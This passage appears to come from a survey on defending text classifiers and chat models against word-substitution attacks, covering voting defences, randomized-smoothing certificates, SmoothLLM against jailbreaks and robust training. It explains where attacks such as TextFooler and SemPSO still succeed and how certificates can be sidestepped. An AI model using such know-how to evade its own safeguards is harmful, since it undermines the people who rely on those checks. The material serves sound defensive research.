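| IMDB | BERT | 93.68% → 93.40% | 82.63% → 3.11% | 92.51% → not completed |
| SNLI | BiLSTM | 84.35% → 80.27% | 72.05% → 22.22% | 50.93% → 26.53% |
| SNLI | BERT | 86.77% → 83.90% | 69.94% → 15.34% | 71.10% → 24.84% |

The defence worked best on IMDB. With BERT, TextFooler succeeded on 6 of 193 reviews (3.11%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 7%). Clean accuracy fell by only 0.28 points. On SNLI, the attacks succeeded more often and clean accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. A single synonym is enough to make BERT fail on most SNLI hypotheses, so the defence often has no combination of substitutions to break up.

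SemPSO, the stronger attack, has no result for BERT on IMDB because attacking a single review took more than three hours. The defence runs BERT 256 times for every text submitted, including those from ordinary users. TextFooler needed about 1,134 runs per review against an undefended BERT, so the same number of submissions would take about 290,000 runs with the defence. The missing result matters because SemPSO succeeded against the defended BiLSTM on IMDB more than twice as often as TextFooler did.

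One of the other SemPSO results is doubtful. For BERT on MR, Huang and colleagues report an accuracy under attack of 72.50% and the success rate of 10.87%, but no whole number of correctly classified texts out of 200 fits both figures.

Huang and colleagues also tested other defences. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, hardly affected SemPSO on MR, where the attack still fooled BERT 73.08% of the time. With the rare-word detector by Mozes and colleagues, TextFooler still had a success rate of 62.30% against BERT on IMDB. Huang and colleagues did not test the two steps of their own defence separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

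#### Votes hide the scores

A voting defence can lower an attack's success rate without making the model's answers much more stable. If all 256 variants vote for the correct label, a harmful substitution may leave the count at 256 and so give a score-based attack such as TextFooler no information to guide its search.

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, measured this effect on SAFER, an earlier voting defence. They used BERT on AG News, where TextFooler succeeded 94.0% of the time without a defence. Against SAFER, TextFooler succeeded 17.6% of the time when SAFER counted votes but 72.4% when it averaged the model's scores over the variants. Zeng and colleagues think vote counting is useful in practice but recommend averaging for testing how well a defence works.

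Huang and colleagues counted votes, so part of the improvement in their table may come from hiding the scores. More generally, *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) states that attackers who know how a defence works can break it if it comes without a proof.

### The gap in the guarantee

The bound on the number of votes applies to the text whose variants are used in the vote. Huang and colleagues measured PR around texts from the test set and found that it exceeded 2/3 in most cases. But the program uses variants of the text it receives, which an attacker may have altered, and a high PR around the original text doesn't guarantee a high PR around the altered one.

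The two scores would be the same if the program could change every word at once and every word in a synonym list had that same list, because the original and altered texts would then have identical perturbation spaces. When the program can change at most 25% of the words, the spaces differ because most of the attacker's words stay in place in any given variant.

Consider again a 20-word sentence that the model mislabels only when two particular synonyms are both present. If each word has five synonyms, PR around the original is about 0.998. An attacker now inserts both synonyms. A random variant with five further substitutions leaves both in place with probability

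$$\frac{15}{20} \times \frac{14}{19} \approx 55\%$$

PR around the altered sentence is therefore only about 0.45, and a vote over 256 variants gives the wrong answer more than 95% of the time.

The result depends on how many of the attacker's words have to stay in place for the model to fail:

| Attacker's words that must all stay | Variants in which they do | PR around the altered text |
|---|---|---|
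| 1 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 28% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 19% | 0.81 |

In this example, the vote corrects attacks that need three or more words but not those that need one or two. Replacing rare words before the vote can help with the smaller attacks, but only if the attacker's words are rarer than the alternatives.

The case for the defence therefore rests on the experiments, not the bound. Huang and colleagues could have narrowed the gap by also measuring PR around the attacked texts, but they report no such measurement.

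### Certificates for word substitution

A certificate is a proof that no permitted attack can change a model's answer on a given text. Jia and colleagues had certified small networks by tracking the range of values that each layer could produce, but this method is hard to apply to a network as large as BERT. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, used randomized smoothing, which means voting over random variants of an input. They proved a limit on how far an attacker's substitutions can shift the vote, so the certificate covers the altered text as well as the original.

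SAFER uses two lists for each word. The first contains the synonyms an attacker may use, and the second contains up to 100 related words for making random variants of the text. To make a variant, SAFER replaces every word in the text with a random choice from that word's second list.

Suppose an attacker replaces "silly" with "daft", and the second lists of these two words share 95 of their 100 entries. In 95% of cases, the random choice is a shared entry, and each shared entry is equally likely whichever word the text contained. The attacker can therefore shift a label's share of the votes by at most 5 percentage points. In general, let $o_i$ be the smallest overlap between the second list of word $i$ and that of any of its synonyms. An attacker who changes up to $R$ words can shift a vote share by at most

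$$b = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{R} o_i$$

where the product covers the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. At worst, the correct label loses $b$ and the runner-up gains $b$, so the answer is safe if the lead is greater than $2b$.

If the vote is 98% to 2%, the answer is safe against any 12 substitutions when every overlap is 0.95, but against only two when every overlap is 0.80. Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the model than its vote shares.

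For many words, the overlap is complete. Ye and colleagues build the second list by following chains of synonyms, so a word's group includes synonyms of its synonyms. If the group has no more than 100 words, all its members share the same second list, and swapping one for another does not affect the vote. SAFER can therefore certify a review even when the attacker may replace every word in it.

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of the IMDB reviews they tested with BERT, meaning that the answer was correct and no permitted substitution could change it. TextFooler had reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. They certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, using a small convolutional network. Each certificate relies on 5,000 random variants and has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. The lead must exceed $2b$ by 4.6 points when there are two labels,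 to allow for sampling error.

A defender who sees only the altered text can still use the certificate. If one word is a synonym of another in SAFER's lists, the reverse is also true, so a certificate for the altered text also covers the original. It proves that the model gives both texts the same label, but not that the label is correct.

#### The cost of changing every word

Using larger word lists to make the random variants makes the vote harder to shift but also damages the text. With the convolutional network on IMDB, lists of up to 20 words gave a certified accuracy of 65.58%, and lists of up to 100 words gave 81.16%. With lists of up to 1,000 words, certified accuracy fell to 65.13% because the model labeled only 67.54% of unaltered reviews correctly.

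The loss of clean accuracy is greatest for short texts. In tests by Huang and colleagues, SAFER lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SNLI from 86.77% to 67.00%. Their own defence, which changes at most a quarter of the words during the vote, kept it at 83.90% but, unlike SAFER, provides no robustness certificate.

SAFER's certificate also assumes that the attacker uses a known synonym list. Zeng and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since some attacks generate substitutes with a language model and others misspell words.

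#### Hiding words

Zeng and colleagues avoid synonym lists by hiding random words. They train the classifier on texts with many words blanked out, and then take a vote over differently blanked copies of the text. If an attacker has changed $d$ of a text's $h$ words and each copy shows $k$ words, the share of copies that show at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \bigg/ \binom{h}{k}$$

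One defense is to have the model classify many copies of a text, each with a different random set of words hidden, and take the majority answer. An attacker can change the model's answer only on copies that show an altered word. An average AG News article has 43 words, so hiding 90% of them leaves four. If the attacker changes five words, about 60% of the copies show none of them, so the leading answer can lose at most about 40 percentage points of the vote. An answer that starts with more than 90% therefore keeps its majority.

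To certify more texts, Zeng and colleagues multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$, the probability that a copy votes for the correct label on the original text, given that it shows at least one of the positions the attacker will change. They estimate $\beta$ for random positions and find it close to the overall vote share. Using this estimate lowers the required share in the example from 90% to about 84%. But attackers don't choose positions at random, and if they choose the words on which the label most depends, $\beta$ may be higher than the estimate. The published certificates are therefore strictly valid only against an attacker who ignores which words matter.

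With RoBERTa, the method certified more than half of the AG News articles against any change to five words, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences against any change to two. Accuracy on AG News was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden. On SST-2, it was 92.4% with 30% hidden, 83.3% with 70% hidden, and 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain that a sentence's sentiment often depends on a few words, and hiding most of the sentence is likely to hide those words.

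#### Other changes and larger models

Text-CRS extends certificates to attackers who reorder, insert or delete words. For reordering, it shuffles the words at random, and for the other changes it adds noise to the word embeddings. Zhang, Hong and colleagues chose a different kind of noise for each type of change. For synonyms, they made close substitutes more likely than distant ones, because they consider it unrealistic to treat all synonyms as equally likely, as SAFER does. Tests with an LSTM and BERT on three datasets gave an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. This is not directly comparable with SAFER's 87.35%, which covers only synonyms on IMDB.

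Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 without access to its parameters. A language model first cuts the input down to its most important words. Their program then replaces random words with synonyms, groups the variants by meaning, keeps only the largest group and takes a vote. The certified radius is the number of words an attacker can change without altering the answer. The table gives the average radius over 2,000 examples per dataset, and both methods use the same shortening step.

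| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (mathematics problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding words (Zeng and colleagues) | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

These radii are small and may not be true guarantees. They apply to the shortened input, but an attacker changes the full text and may affect which words remain after the shortening.

The proof also assumes that the original and attacked texts turn into the same variant whenever all the altered words are replaced. This is true if the program chooses replacements using only the words that remain. But CluCERT replaces words with their synonyms, so an attacker's word can still influence the variant.

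Wang and colleagues prove that keeping only the largest group of variants increases the radius if it raises the correct label's vote share and lowers the others, but they assume without proof that it changes the shares this way. Their bound on the shift in votes also doesn't cover an attacker who changes which variants end up in the largest group.

#### Smoothing for chat models

SmoothLLM applies the same idea to chat models. It tries to block prompts designed to elicit objectionable content by randomly altering several copies of each prompt and combining the model's responses. Robey (2024) includes it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) aims to add a proof to this kind of defence. It points out that the standard theory of smoothing assumes continuous noise, which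 has no direct meaning for tokens.

Smoothing also needs a model that is stable under the random changes it makes, because a vote cannot correct an attack if most of the random variants have lost the information the model needs. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a classifier of text and images under smoothing fell from 100% to 75.71% when the noise level for tokens anywhere in the prompt was 10%, and to 32.38% when it was 25%. When the noise affected only tokens appended to the prompt, accuracy at 25% was still 94.85%.

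### Training for the average or the worst case

Training can also raise PR directly, which makes a vote more reliable. Huang and colleagues drew random variants of each training text and added the ones the model got wrong to the training data only if the text's PR was below 2/3. Their method finds these variants while measuring PR, so it doesn't need the slow attacks that ordinary adversarial training uses to find examples.

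The table shows success rates against BERT on SNLI, with the voting defence in place throughout:

| Training | TextFooler success | SemPSO success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.34% | 24.84% | 83.90% |
| Adversarial examples added everywhere | 16.27% | 20.13% | 82.05% |
| Failures added only where PR was low | 12.96% | 15.09% | 81.90% |

The selective method did best against both attacks but lost two points of clean accuracy. Each success rate comes from about 160 texts, so the differences for TextFooler could easily be due to chance. The drop of almost ten points for SemPSO is more convincing. On MR, where BERT was already weakly robust around nearly all texts, selective training left TextFooler's success rate almost unchanged, at 9.30% compared with 8.89%.

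Researchers who work on images have compared a wider range of training methods. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each training image and minimises the loss on it. Other methods draw random changes $\delta$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathcal{R}\big(\mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\mathcal{R}$ summarises its values over the random changes. The simplest choice for $\mathcal{R}$ is the average. Probabilistically robust learning, which Robey and others proposed in 2022, uses the average over the worst part of the distribution instead. If the program draws 20 random versions of an image and the worst part is 10%, it trains on the two with the highest losses. The aim is to withstand most changes instead of all of them, at a lower cost than adversarial training.

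*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 image models. In most cases, adversarial training did better than methods designed for probabilistic robustness against both attacks and random noise, with little or no extra computation. Those methods did have higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between performance on training and test data. The benchmark has no text models, so the results may not hold for word substitutions, where an attack is slower and the possible changes are discrete.

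*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines the two approaches. It starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that relates failures to loss. A classifier that mislabels an input gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that input is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the average loss over random variants is 0.07, at most about 10% of them can be failures.

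Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir's program draws adversarial examples and gives each a weight that falls exponentially with its loss. For three examples with losses of 1, 2 and 4, and a scaling constant of 1, the weights are about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the example with the highest loss has little influence. In the exact formula, the weights fully cancel the bias toward harmful examples, leaving the average loss on random noise. In practice the program uses a small batch of adversarial examples, which only approximates that average, so the training still differs from simply adding noise. They report that the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that the same weights can also improve it when added to standard adversarial training.
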